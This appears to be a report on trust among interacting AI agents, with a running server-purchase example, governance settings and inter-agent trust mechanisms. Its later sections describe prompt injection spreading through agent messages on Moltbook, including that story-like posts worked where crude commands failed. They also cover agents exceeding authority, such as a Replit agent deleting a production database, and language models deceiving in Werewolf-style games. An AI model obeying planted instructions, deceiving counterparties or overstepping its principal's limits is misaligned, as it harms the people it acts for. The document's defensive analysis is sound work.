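# Building trust among interacting AI systems and the organisations that deploy them

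## What trust means when AI agents deal with one another

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to work through a task in steps, repeatedly planning, acting through software tools and observing the result. Companies use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and some agents now deal with agents that belong to other companies. When one firm's purchasing agent asks another firm's sales agent for a price, neither firm controls both agents, and each must decide how much to accept without checking. Trusting another party means relying on it without full checking when it could let you down.

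Philosophers and sociologists developed most of the vocabulary of trust with people in mind, and only some of it fits software agents well. The dispute over whether anyone can trust a machine at all is about the parts that fit badly, especially the idea that trust depends on another's good will.

### Agents and the parties behind them

An agent works in a loop of planning, acting and observing, unlike a program that sends one prompt to a language model and returns the answer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by Australia's industry department, divides an agent into three parts. The model plans. A harness, the software around the model, turns its outputs into actions and feeds the outcomes back, and may hold an action until a person approves it. A scaffold gives the model particular tools and services, such as a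 memory. Two agents that run on the same model can behave quite differently because different people wrote their harnesses and chose their tools.

Agents affect one another through what Reid and colleagues call links. A link can be a structured call to another system's interface, a message in ordinary language, or a file that both agents can read and write. Every link needs a medium, and organisations can build shared infrastructure on it, meaning the protocols, registries, logs, payment systems and marketplaces through which their agents interact. How far a firm can govern a link depends on whether it runs every agent involved, shares rules with the organisations that run the others, or can assume no common rules.

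Such dealings are still at an early stage. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026. They found few that deliberately connect agents to one another, and customer-facing agents mostly did narrow jobs under strict limits. Consumers, who need nobody's approval, have moved faster, and their agents have started to use company services meant for people.

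Several organisations are usually involved in one agent's work. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The deployer puts it to work and sets its permissions. The developer builds the underlying model, and infrastructure operators run the systems through which agents interact. Often there is also a vendor, because companies now sell agents as a service, which lets a firm use an agent without employing technical staff.

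For example, a mid-sized engineering firm gives its purchasing agent authority to spend up to $20,000 in an online marketplace. Looking for server hardware, the agent finds a supplier whose sales agent comes from an outside vendor. Both agents happen to run on the same developer's model.

| Party | Part in the purchase | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Principal and deployer of the purchasing agent | The $20,000 limit and what the agent may buy |
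| Supplier | Principal and deployer of the sales agent | Stock, delivery and the prices the agent may offer |
| Agent vendor | Builds and hosts the sales agent | The sales agent's harness, tools and updates |
| Model developer | Builds the model under both agents | The model's training and its versions |
| Marketplace operator | Runs the place where the agents meet | Admission, listings, messages and payment |

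The buyer has a contract with the marketplace and will have one with the supplier if the deal goes through. It has no contract with the vendor, whose software it is about to exchange messages with, and it probably does not know the vendor's name.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In her influential 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. She first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Her example is a local shop where somebody has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers who have nowhere else to go keep buying because they rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. They trust the shopkeeper only to the extent that they count on him to want no harm to come to them. Kant's neighbours, who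 used his regular habits as a clock, merely relied on him. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

She then describes trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has some discretion in looking after it. B can fail that trust by overreaching as well as by neglecting C. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she meant it kindly. A purchasing agent authorised to buy two servers makes the same mistake if it adds a support contract because the contract scores as good value, even if the total stays under $20,000.

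Russell Hardin, in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), based trust on the trusted party's self-interest, where Baier had based it on good will. He argued that I trust you because you value the continuation of our relationship and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account. In his words, which the research project InterPARES Trust reproduces among its definitions, "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". A supplier that hopes for next year's order fits this account well.

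Both accounts have known problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* tests Hardin's with an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes to have them around to daydream about. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. A commercial equivalent is a supplier that ships promptly to win repeat orders but quietly sells its customers' purchasing histories. Its interest in keeping the relationship gives it little reason to protect anything the customer wouldn't notice. Against Baier's account, the same entry objects that people trust strangers without presuming any good will in them, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Hardin's account is still more useful for buying servers, because a buyer can investigate how much repeat business is at stake and who would hear about a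 fraud, while good will is harder to investigate.

Onora O'Neill, another philosopher, shifted attention from the one who trusts to the one who is trusted. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she argues for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy, rather than more trust in general. The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted too much. Trustworthiness comes first, and judging it means asking whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) applies this to institutions and observes that many failures of trustworthiness exploit a gap in knowledge between the two sides. Dealings between agents have such a gap from the start, since the buyer sees the sales agent's messages but not its instructions.

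The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is justified, because it rests on good evidence, from trust that is well-grounded, because the trusted party deserves it. A buyer can check a seller carefully and still be defrauded, or skip the checks and still receive the servers it ordered. For agents, a working definition is that trust is warranted when it rests on good evidence of trustworthiness and the truster would withdraw it if that evidence changed. The second condition matters more with software than with people, since a vendor can replace a sales agent overnight.

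Past some threshold, according to the encyclopedia, the more one party monitors and constrains another, the less it is trusting that party. If the buyer releases no money until its own engineers have tested both machines for a week, it is placing little trust in the supplier, and it has to pay for the testing. A firm has to decide which checks are worth paying for and what to leave to trust.

### From trust in people to trust in AI

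Researchers have tried to give software agents a working notion of trust since at least 1994, when Marsh's doctoral thesis, *Formalizing Trust as a Computational Concept*, based a model of trust on social and psychological factors. Others later designed trust and reputation systems that help agents find trustworthy trading partners.

The phrase "ecosystem of trust" comes from the European Commission's February 2020 white paper on artificial intelligence, where it concerned people's trust in AI rather than trust between AI agents. The Commission paired it with an "ecosystem of excellence", which covered research, skills and investment. The ecosystem of trust was a proposed regulatory framework with binding requirements for high-risk uses of AI, covering matters such as training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The framework was meant to give citizens the confidence to use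 AI and companies the legal certainty to build it.

A year later, *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) proposed a formal definition of a person's trust in an AI model. It replaced general good will with a contract, which may be explicit or implicit. A person trusts a model to keep a particular contract, such as being accurate on a certain kind of input, and accepts being vulnerable if it fails. The trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. If changing the model's ability to keep the contract would not change the person's trust, that trust is unwarranted.

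The test also applies to a purchasing agent that accepts any listing with a five-star badge. If the quality of those listings collapsed, the agent would still accept them, so its reliance on the badge is unwarranted even in a year when every server arrives in good condition.

Trust on all these accounts involves accepting a risk, but the buyer's agent has nothing at risk because the money is the buyer's. It seems best to say that the buyer does the trusting and the agent carries out a policy on when to stop checking, which the buyer either wrote or left to the model.

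### Whether anyone can trust software

If trust means relying on another's good will, nobody can trust an AI sales agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an alarm clock, which disappoints its owner when it breaks but doesn't betray her. On this view, the same is true of an AI agent, even though it is more complicated. People who study agents tend to accept that they lack good will. Reid and colleagues, for example, explain that when they write of agents "negotiating" or "colluding", they mean a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying human-like intent or moral agency.

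Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review decades of research in which people extend politeness and reciprocity to computers while knowing that they are machines. They do not conclude from this that machines have human intentions or moral commitments. A user's warm feeling about a courteous sales agent reflects how the user responds to courtesy and is not evidence of the agent's intentions.

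The comparison with a clock fails in one respect, because a purchasing agent has what Baier treats as the other ingredient of trust, discretion over how to look after something. It chooses among suppliers, weighs delivery dates against prices and fills in whatever its instructions left vague. Its users have entrusted it with something but have no good will to count on, which is in some ways a worse position than trusting a person or relying on a clock. A good record on past tasks also supports weaker predictions than it would for a clock, because the next task may call for a choice that earlier ones did not.

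The usual reply is to place trust in the organisations that build the agent, run it and answer for it. There are good reasons for this. Reid and colleagues point out that agent identities are transient and that dismissal or liability cannot deter an agent, and they want an identifiable, answerable party for each one. Hardin's mechanism also needs somebody who values the relationship. The supplier may well value it, but the running copy of its sales agent may end with the session.

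Whether a firm can be trustworthy is disputed. Clark's doctoral thesis, *The Foundations of Corporate Trustworthiness* (2024), examines how, if at all, something like a business could be trustworthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would accept talk of trust in institutions only where it shares important features with trust between persons. A company has no feelings towards its customers, but it does have staff, rules and an interest in further orders. O'Neill and Bardrick judge an institution's trustworthiness in specific matters, and their approach can be used without settling what kind of thing a company is.

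In practice, a decent organisation can deploy an unreliable agent. Reid and colleagues note that language models fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks and react to small changes in wording, so an honest supplier's sales agent may promise a warranty that does not exist. The supplier's honesty makes it more likely to put things right afterwards, which is valuable, but does not make the promise true. Some agents also have no organisation behind them, only a consumer who installed the agent and approved its use.

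The objection is correct about trust in Baier's sense, but it changes less than one might expect. The buyer needs evidence that the sales agent is reliable and a reason to trust whoever will answer for the agent's mistakes, and neither can replace the other. "Trusting an agent" is harmless shorthand as long as it covers both.

### The agent, the organisation and the infrastructure

If the buyer pays and no usable servers arrive, the fault could lie with the sales agent, the supplier or the marketplace. The agent may have quoted for memory that does not fit the machines, the supplier may have taken the money with no stock in the warehouse, or the marketplace may have sent the payment to the wrong account. These failures look alike to the buyer at first, but different evidence would have warned of each: tests of the agent on similar orders, the supplier's accounts and delivery history, and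 an inspection of how the marketplace handles payments.

Reliance on infrastructure differs from other kinds of reliance, and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000) describes the difference as one between confidence and trust. People are confident that cars will not suddenly leave the road and hit them. They consider no alternative, and if a car does hit them, they blame something outside themselves. Trust, by contrast, requires a choice. Someone who buys a used car could have declined, and regrets the decision if the car turns out to be bad. Luhmann adds that trust is involved only when the possible damage exceeds the advantage sought; otherwise the choice is a matter of calculation.

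Suppose the marketplace supplier asks for $18,400 in advance and the buyer's usual dealer charges $20,000. By choosing the supplier, the buyer would risk $18,400 to save $1,600, which is a clear case of trust in Luhmann's sense. The buyer's reliance on the banking system that carries the payment is closer to confidence. Luhmann says much the same of money, which people accept as part of everyday life without deciding whether to.

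Luhmann notes that confidence turns into trust once people can avoid the relationship, and that trust turns back into confidence when they come to think their choice has no influence. A buyer who chooses between two comparable marketplaces is trusting the operator of the one they pick. If a single marketplace dominates, buyers merely put up with it and can't discipline the operator by threatening to leave, so someone other than its customers has to ensure that it behaves well.

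Technical design does not remove this dependence. Blockchains are shared ledgers that many computers maintain together. De Filippi (2022), drawing on Luhmann and on an earlier article with Morshed Mannan and Wessel Reijers, argues that a blockchain is better described as a confidence machine than as "trustless", its promoters' term, because users stop depending on a particular bank and depend on the system instead. Such a ledger might show beyond dispute that the buyer paid, but it cannot make the supplier ship. Audits and other forms of oversight do not remove the dependence either because, as O'Neill argues in *A Point of View*, systems of accountability help only if people have reason to trust those systems.

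### Why trust does not pass along a chain

If a buyer trusts a supplier and the supplier trusts its agent vendor, it doesn't follow that the buyer can trust the vendor. On Baier's three-place account, trust involves what is entrusted as well as who trusts whom, and here the things entrusted differ. The supplier trusts the vendor with its sales, which means keeping the agent running, answering quickly and getting a good price. The buyer would have to trust the vendor to describe the stock accurately, for example, or to be discreet about any budget figures the buyer's own agent accidentally reveals. A sales agent that is very good at discovering how much a customer can spend helps the supplier at the buyer's expense. Hardin's account supports the same conclusion, because the vendor values its relationship with the supplier, which pays it, and may hardly know that the buyer exists.

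Even when both parties care about the same thing, a party that relies on the other's conclusion without seeing its evidence has less reason to be confident. Suppose a supplier tests a sales agent and puts the chance that it describes hardware correctly at 95%. The buyer has not seen the tests. It believes there is a 90% chance that the supplier tested properly, and if the supplier did not, it would put the agent's chance of being correct at 50%. The buyer's own estimate is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905, so the estimated chance of a wrong description nearly doubles, from 5% to 9.5%. For someone who relies on the buyer's opinion, with the same doubts about the buyer's care, it rises to more than 13%. These percentages are invented, and confidence would fall less if the estimate for an improperly tested agent were higher than 50%.

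The supplier can share the test results so that the buyer can judge them for itself, or it can promise to honour whatever its sales agent quotes. With that promise, the buyer no longer needs an opinion of the vendor and again relies on its trust in the supplier, now on a matter they have spelled out.

### Identity and trustworthiness

A credential is a signed digital statement about an agent or organisation that others can check. If the sales agent presents one with a valid signature, the buyer can be fairly sure whose agent it is dealing with. The buyer still doesn't know whether the servers exist, the description is right or the supplier honours its warranties. Madoff's investors knew exactly who he was, and by O'Neill and Bardrick's account he took billions from hundreds of them over almost two decades. It would also be a mistake to assume that a new supplier is dishonest because it has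 no credential that anyone recognises.

Proof of identity is still useful because the buyer needs to know that delivery records and test results concern the party it is now dealing with, and whom to ask for a refund. But identity ties this evidence to a software agent less securely than to a person, because the vendor can change the underlying model overnight while the supplier's name and credential stay the same. Earlier test results may then describe a system that is no longer in use.

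The buyer also could not learn from two valid credentials that its own agent and the supplier's run on the same model. If that model misreads a certain memory specification, both agents may make the same mistake and agree that the parts fit. Their agreement would give the buyer little more evidence than asking one of them twice, even though the agents are separately identified and come from two real companies.

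## Working out who governs each interaction

Before a firm lets its agents deal with other firms' agents, it needs to know who has power over each connection, because that determines which protections are available. The engineering firm buying servers can lower its own agent's spending limit in a minute. It cannot alter the supplier's sales agent at all and has to rely on the supplier or the marketplace to do so. A firm can work through its connections in five steps:

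1. List the agents, the principal behind each one, the channels through which they affect one another and the outside services they depend on.
2. For each link, find the least governance that the two ends have in common.
3. Name whoever could stop, correct or make good a failure on that link.
4. Set the stakes: the most the firm could lose, and whether it could reverse the action.
5. Decide whether to stay out, restrict the agent or join a shared framework.

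Some interactions are easy to leave off the first list. Agents that work for different employees can affect one another through a shared calendar or codebase, even if nobody connected them on purpose. When a customer sends an AI browser to a service portal built for human customers, the browser adds another agent to the interaction. Reid and colleagues warn that firms may wrongly classify such a portal as a system they fully control.

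Agents can use a common protocol without having common governance. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) compares the problems that five protocols address, such as which agent should handle a task or how agents exchange messages. None of the five addresses how agents should govern collective decisions. Two agents can exchange correctly formatted messages even though nobody has decided what happens if one side breaks a commitment.

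### The three governance settings

The framework by Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, sorts deployments into three settings by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents. Trust has a different basis in each setting.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. For example, an insurer might govern all the agents that pass its claims from intake to assessment. Trust rests on provenance, meaning the organisation knows each agent directly because it chose the agent's goals, permissions and surroundings.

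Federated governance covers agents of several organisations that have accepted a common framework. Trust rests on mediation through an agreement and shared infrastructure. The agreement binds the organisations on matters such as liability and disputes, while the infrastructure enforces message formats, checks identities or monitors the whole group for problems. The participants may write the agreement themselves, or a single operator may set the terms, as a marketplace does. The participants' interests may coincide or conflict. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data, whereas sellers in a marketplace compete under its rules.

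In open governance, no central body sets rules and no shared framework covers both sides. Firms distrust counterparties by default, so they either verify what a counterparty tells them or limit the harm it could do. Participants can still adopt voluntary standards and build registries to support them, but the standards apply only to those who opt in. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance, an idea familiar from Elinor Ostrom's work on common resources.

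The governance setting depends on where a firm deploys its agent, not on how capable the agent is. A very capable agent that only sorts the firm's own invoices is under singular governance, while a simple chatbot on a public website may interact with anyone's agent. Reid and colleagues count any unit with its own governing authority as an organisation, so two divisions of the same firm have a federated link if they set separate rules for their agents.

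### How control moves out of the deployer's reach

Suppose an agent starts placing wrong orders. Under singular governance, the firm switches it off, along with any agents that agent has started. In a marketplace, the buyer can withdraw its own agent, but only the supplier or the operator can stop the sales agent. The operator can also build in a delay before purchases become final, which gives people on both sides time to object. In the open setting, nobody can halt a stranger's agent everywhere it operates, and the buyer can only refuse to deal with it.

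How a firm can test its agents' interactions also depends on who controls the agents. A firm that controls all of them can run them together in an isolated copy of the system and observe how they behave. Participants in a federation need one another's cooperation for such a test, so their agreement may have to require it. A firm that expects to deal with unknown agents has to build imitations of them, and the results are only as reliable as its guesses about how those agents will behave.

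Even inside a federation, an individual deployer cannot prevent some failures. If thousands of buying agents respond to the same small price cut by switching sellers at once, the market may swing violently even though each agent is following its instructions correctly. Reid and colleagues suggest mandatory delays and automatic pauses for this case, but only whoever runs the shared infrastructure can impose them. For failures that spread across an open environment, they suggest only that the deployer treat every counterparty as untrusted and take part in the standards bodies and consortia that are developing better arrangements.

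Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, observe that some protections work even if few others adopt them, such as a layer that lets people intervene in an agent's actions or a way to undo them. Agent identifiers, however, are useful only if other parties recognise them, and a communication protocol needs both sides to use it. A small firm with a limited budget can therefore get more from an approval step on its own agent than from an identifier that its suppliers cannot read.

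Mediation also creates a party on whom everyone depends. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) discusses SAGA, a research system in which a central provider enforces the rules for how agents deal with each other, and judges it strong within one administrative domain. Across a wider network, however, it requires a provider that everyone trusts. The buyer faces a small version of this problem, because the marketplace operator can protect it from a bad supplier but could also favour one.

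### What firms had deployed by mid-2026

In their consultations, Reid and colleagues found few deliberate connections between agents. They describe two patterns of use. Inside firms, agents mostly help staff with work that a person can review or, for code, that software can check. Public-facing agents turn submitted documents into structured data or answer questions from a handbook of standard procedures. When several agents share such a task, one usually routes the request to a specialist along with the whole conversation, and often only one agent is active at a time, so two agents have little chance to misunderstand each other.

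Coding tools went further by starting extra agents to work on parts of a job in parallel. But most of the startups Reid and colleagues knew of supplied tightly limited agents, even though startups might be expected to take more risk.

This account is based on conversations with representatives of selected firms, and its acknowledgements thank ten people for advice on industry practice. It gives no counts or percentages, so readers cannot tell what share of firms follow any of these practices. It is presented as a snapshot of a new and fast-moving field.

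Deployments in the same framework show where the boundary was shifting. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets holders of certain bank cards authorise an agent to buy for them and lets the merchant see that an agent made the purchase. Reid and colleagues also cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to tools. The share of these servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. A firm may therefore depend on software written by other people's agents before it has negotiated with any of them.

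### Mapping the server purchase

The running case includes all three settings, even though the buyer might describe it simply as a marketplace purchase.

| Link | Setting | What the buyer relies on | Who can act if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's staff and purchasing agent | Singular | Provenance | The buyer |
| Purchasing agent and sales agent, through the marketplace | Federated | The marketplace's rules | Each firm for its own agent; the operator for both |
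| Purchasing agent and marketplace payment system | Federated | The operator's terms | The operator |
| Supplier and its sales agent, which the vendor hosts | Singular, on the supplier's side | The supplier's word | The supplier and the vendor |
| Both agents and the model developer | An outside dependency, not a link between agents | The developer's terms | The developer; the buyer can change its own agent's model |
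| Purchasing agent and a hardware specification page on the public web | Open | Its own checks | The buyer, by limiting what the agent reads and does |

The fourth row follows a rule in the framework that treats an organisation and its AI vendor as jointly deploying one agent. The rule keeps the supplier accountable, but it can make the supplier seem to have more control than it does. If only the vendor can stop or update the sales agent, the supplier may need hours to do what the table implies it can do at once. The buyer should ask about this before placing a large order.

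Classifying links one at a time can also obscure how they affect each other. The specification page may contain text that the purchasing agent mistakes for an instruction, and the agent can then make a mistaken payment through a marketplace whose rules otherwise protect it. This makes an agent about as exposed as its least governed link. The buyer can reduce the danger by having a second agent, which cannot spend money, read the web and pass on only fixed fields such as memory type and quantity.

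A link can also move a deal to a different setting partway through. If the sales agent sends a link and proposes finishing the negotiation there, a buying agent that follows the link is no longer under the marketplace's rules, possibly without anyone at the buyer noticing. A list of permitted services prevents this, but it also means the agent will never find some suppliers.

### When a firm's own agent exceeds its authority

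The word "provenance" is the weak point of the framework's labels. Even when a firm knows exactly who built and configured its agent, the agent may still exceed its authority.

Reid and colleagues give an example close to the running case. A buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the buyer realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit in its access system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, and it commits the firm to more than the new limit. The agent's origin was as expected, and the supplier did nothing wrong. The error was on a singular link, but it caused a loss on a federated one because the deal crosses a boundary between firms. The buyer therefore can't simply cancel the deal and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

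An agent can also exceed its authority when its limits are up to date. It may interpret an instruction in a way its principal didn't intend. A purchasing agent may also treat an order as approved because another of the firm's agents, which has no authority to buy, asked for it. Reid and colleagues also cite two publicised cases in which an agent damaged the property of the people it worked for: a Replit coding agent deleted a live production database, and an OpenClaw agent deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director. Two cases don't show how often such failures happen, but unknown provenance wasn't the problem in either.

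An agent's origin stays the same however badly it behaves. Trust based on origin alone would therefore persist even after evidence showed that the agent was untrustworthy, so it fails the test for warranted trust. Provenance does allow the firm to inspect the agent, test it, narrow its permissions and stop it. Reid and colleagues do not suggest that this is enough by itself. They devote a long chapter to failures under singular governance, and one of their remedies, rechecking authority at every consequential action, would have blocked the purchase above the new limit.

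### Six grounds for relying on a counterparty

On federated and open links, the buyer lacks that control over the other side and has to decide what to ask for instead. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six mechanisms that designers of agent protocols use. The comparison is conceptual and involved no experiments, so it is more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often each mechanism fails. For the server purchase, the six would work roughly as follows.

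| Trust model | What the buyer would ask of the supplier | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The sales agent's own description of itself and the stock | Nobody has checked it, and a language model may overstate its abilities |
| Brief | A credential from an issuer the buyer accepts, such as proof of reseller status | It depends on the issuer and can stay valid after conduct gets worse |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence, such as which software the agent runs | It is costly and covers only what the parties can specify and check |
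| Stake | A deposit that the supplier forfeits if it breaks the terms | Someone must establish fault, and cheating may bring in more than the deposit |
| Reputation | A record of ratings from earlier customers | Fake identities and collusion can distort it, and newcomers have none |
| Constraint | Limits on what the sales agent can do | Someone must foresee the dangerous actions, and tight limits make the agent less useful |

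Hu and Rong describe constraint as a substitute for trust, and the buyer can apply it to its own agent without asking the supplier for anything. The other five need a counterparty willing to provide something and, in most cases, a third party to issue, judge or store it.

In this purchase, a $5,000 stake would hardly deter a supplier that planned to keep an $18,400 payment. A supplier could also earn good ratings on small orders and then cheat on a large one. Cryptographic proof avoids both problems, but it cannot show that two servers are in a warehouse. It can show that the sales agent signed the quotation, which would help in a later dispute. Even a flawless proof that software ran as specified would not show that the specification served the buyer.

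Existing protocols combine these mechanisms differently. Google's Agent2Agent protocol relies mainly on claims, which each agent publishes in a descriptive file, and on constraints that the deploying firms impose. This suits participants who already know each other. The Agent Payments Protocol, from Google, PayPal and others, adds signed mandates that record what a user authorised. Hu and Rong point out that a mandate is evidence that an agent had permission to buy, but not that it reasoned soundly about what to buy.

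For agents with no previous relationship, Ethereum's *ERC-8004* proposes public registries for identity, reputation and independent checks, with security proportional to the value at risk in tasks ranging from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), the blockchain holds only pointers and digital fingerprints, while most of the evidence is stored elsewhere. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reports Mafrur and Khusumanegara's finding that many agents have registered but operational activity is shallow, with the richer evidence concentrated in a small subset. A buyer who finds a supplier in such a registry might therefore learn little more than that it has registered.

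Hu and Rong recommend requiring stronger safeguards as the possible harm grows. For small, reversible payments, they would accept signed instructions, narrow permissions and modest deposits. For actions with significant consequences, they call for strong proofs or several independent validators, plus a stake matched to the worst-case loss. An advance payment of $18,400 probably belongs in the second group, but much of the evidence they recommend for that group does not exist for boxes of hardware. The buyer would do better to change the deal so that less depends on the supplier.

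### Staying out, restricting the agent or joining a framework

Reid and colleagues describe three choices for a firm in the open setting, the same three that end the mapping procedure. The firm can stay out. It can restrict its agent to narrow goals and a few harmless actions, which gives up much of the flexibility that made an agent attractive. Or it can give a more autonomous agent the means to find and verify others that follow the same voluntary standards. The last choice depends on infrastructure that they consider largely immature, with no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials. Joining a marketplace that has an operator is more practical for the buyer.

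The usual dealer charges $20,000, so a buyer that turns down the $18,400 offer gives up a saving of $1,600. Suppose that if an order fails, the buyer loses whatever it has paid and then buys from the dealer anyway. If the agent pays the full $18,400 in advance, a failure costs $20,000 more than a success, so the purchase is worthwhile on average only when the chance of failure is below 8% ($1,600 ÷ $20,000).

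If the buyer restricts its agent to a 25% deposit of $4,600, with the rest due on delivery, a failure costs the lost deposit plus the $1,600 saving, or $6,200, and the threshold rises to about 26%. If the buyer pays in full through a marketplace scheme that charges 2% and refunds 90% of a failed order, the threshold is about 36%. These terms are invented, and the calculations exclude delay, staff time and anything the agent reveals during the negotiation, such as the buyer's spending limit, which a refund cannot make private again.

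The buyer still needs to estimate the chance of failure and compare it with those thresholds. A marketplace operator may have delivery records for hundreds of orders. Reid and colleagues warn that in an open environment, evidence from behaviour builds up only over repeated dealings, and a hostile counterparty can easily manipulate it. The deposit limit is most useful there, because the buyer can set it without knowing the chance of failure and will lose at most $4,600 of its payment.

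## How trust between agents goes wrong

A deposit limits the buyer's loss when an order fails, but the buyer may still not know why it failed. The buyer may have been wrong to trust a message, the supplier's intentions, a tool, the agreement of several agents, or its own purchasing agent. These mistakes leave different traces and need different fixes. Most of the evidence about them comes from a social network for agents, a party game and two security tests in which agents attacked outsiders. Little comes from commerce, because few firms deliberately connect their agents.

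### Messages that work as instructions

A language model receives its principal's instructions and whatever else it reads as one stream of text, so text from a stranger can change what the agent does. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that it may also spread, because one agent's output becomes another's input. A purchasing agent that picks up a planted instruction from one supplier might repeat it in its next message to another supplier.

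Whether an instruction spreads depends on how many agents read an affected agent's messages and what fraction of them obey the instruction and pass it on. If 40 agents read each message and 2% pass the instruction on, each affected agent produces 0.8 new ones, and the outbreak dies out after reaching about five agents on average (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8)). At 3%, each affected agent produces 1.2 new ones, and the outbreak can keep growing. The percentages are invented, but the example shows that a small change in how well agents resist can determine whether an outbreak dies out, and that a firm can't judge the danger by testing only its own agent.

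Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents, let researchers look outside the laboratory for messages with embedded instructions aimed at the agents that read them. Riegler and Gautam's *Risk Assessment Report: Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Simula, 2026) reports such instructions in 506 (2.6%) of 19,802 posts from 72 hours at the end of January 2026. One account wrote 60 of the 506, nearly all duplicates, which asked agents to upvote posts and follow another account.

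The 506 posts are attempts, and the count doesn't show how many agents obeyed. A test by the security firm Zenity Labs comes closer to measuring this. According to The Decoder, Zenity's researchers published Moltbook posts with links to a site they controlled, and more than 1,000 separate agent endpoints visited it within a week. The researchers stopped at a harmless request. They also found that posts written as stories worked where crude commands failed, so a count of obvious commands may miss the messages that matter most. Neither study measured whether agents passed instructions on, and following a link doesn't show that they did.

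People were behind much of the manipulation on Moltbook. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler explains that the most prolific manipulators had been instructed to act that way. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that human operators could post by script, and dates two spam campaigns to 31 January, shortly before Moltbook began to verify that its users were agents. Studies of posting times disagree about how closely people were involved. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found daily rhythms that matched human time zones in data up to 5 February, whereas *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) found posts spread almost evenly over the day in a larger collection. That collection includes 9,247 posts with prompt injection. Moltbook is therefore good evidence that people will attack agents through other agents, but weaker evidence that agents start such attacks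 unprompted.

An operator would notice this failure when the agent does something its principal's instructions don't call for, soon after reading outside content. For example, the purchasing agent might open a site unrelated to servers. Another sign is the same odd phrase appearing in the output of agents that have no reason to share it.

### Honest messages with different meanings

A message can mislead without anyone attacking the system. Suppose the sales agent enters 18,400 in the marketplace's price field. The supplier's system leaves out 10% sales tax, but the buyer's system assumes that prices include it. The real cost is $20,240, which is above the buying agent's $20,000 limit and $240 more than the usual dealer charges, if the dealer's price includes tax. The message still has a valid signature and the correct format, and the price is accurate as the supplier understands it.

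Other fields can be misread in the same way. "In stock" can mean that the servers are on a shelf, or that the supplier can order them from the manufacturer. A memory figure of 512 gigabytes can describe one server or two combined. Older software often rejects a field it can't interpret, but a language model tends to choose the likelier reading and continue. If both agents choose the same wrong reading, they'll agree with each other but be wrong about what is in the supplier's warehouse.

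Errors caused by mismatched definitions repeat, which helps distinguish them from fraud or carelessness. If every invoice from one supplier comes to exactly 10% more than the quotation, the two firms probably define a price differently. They can check this before any money moves by each calculating the total for a sample order and comparing the results. Better still, the marketplace can require fields for the unit and tax basis alongside each price.

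### Counterparties that deceive

A supplier's agent may also mislead on purpose, because the supplier told it to or because it pursues a sale in ways the supplier never considered. Purchasing agents seem to be poor at noticing this. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had language models play the party game Werewolf. Two of the eight players were werewolves, who secretly removed a player each night and hid their identity during the day, when everyone debated and voted on whom to expel. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was.

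The werewolves won 70 of 100 games, the villagers' side won 10, and 20 had no winner. It's hard to tell how much of this came from skill at lying, because Agarwal and colleagues don't name the models. They also give no win rate for players who vote at random, so the rules themselves may favour the werewolves.

The detection results are more useful, although they look better than they are. Observers were reportedly right 72% of the time when they called a statement deceptive, and caught 48% of deceptive statements, but the counts in the same table give 77% and 57%. Speakers had labelled the statement deceptive in 1,228 of the 1,711 judgements, so the observers' suspicion added very little: an observer that called every statement deceptive would also have been right 72% of the time. By the end of the games, villagers were on average more suspicious of the seer (53.7%) and the doctor (51.7%),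 who were on their side, than of the werewolves (46.0%).

The labels have problems too. Ordinary villagers, who had little reason to lie, marked 107 of their 150 statements as deceptive. The abstract counts 7,320 statements and reports that werewolves deceived in 31% of turns, while the results section analyses 324 statements and gives an overall deception rate of 69.4%. *WOLF* suggests that detection is weak but does not reliably measure how weak. It agrees with earlier work that Agarwal and colleagues review, such as the game *Hoodwinked*, in which impostors played by GPT-4 lied convincingly and other players seldom caught them.

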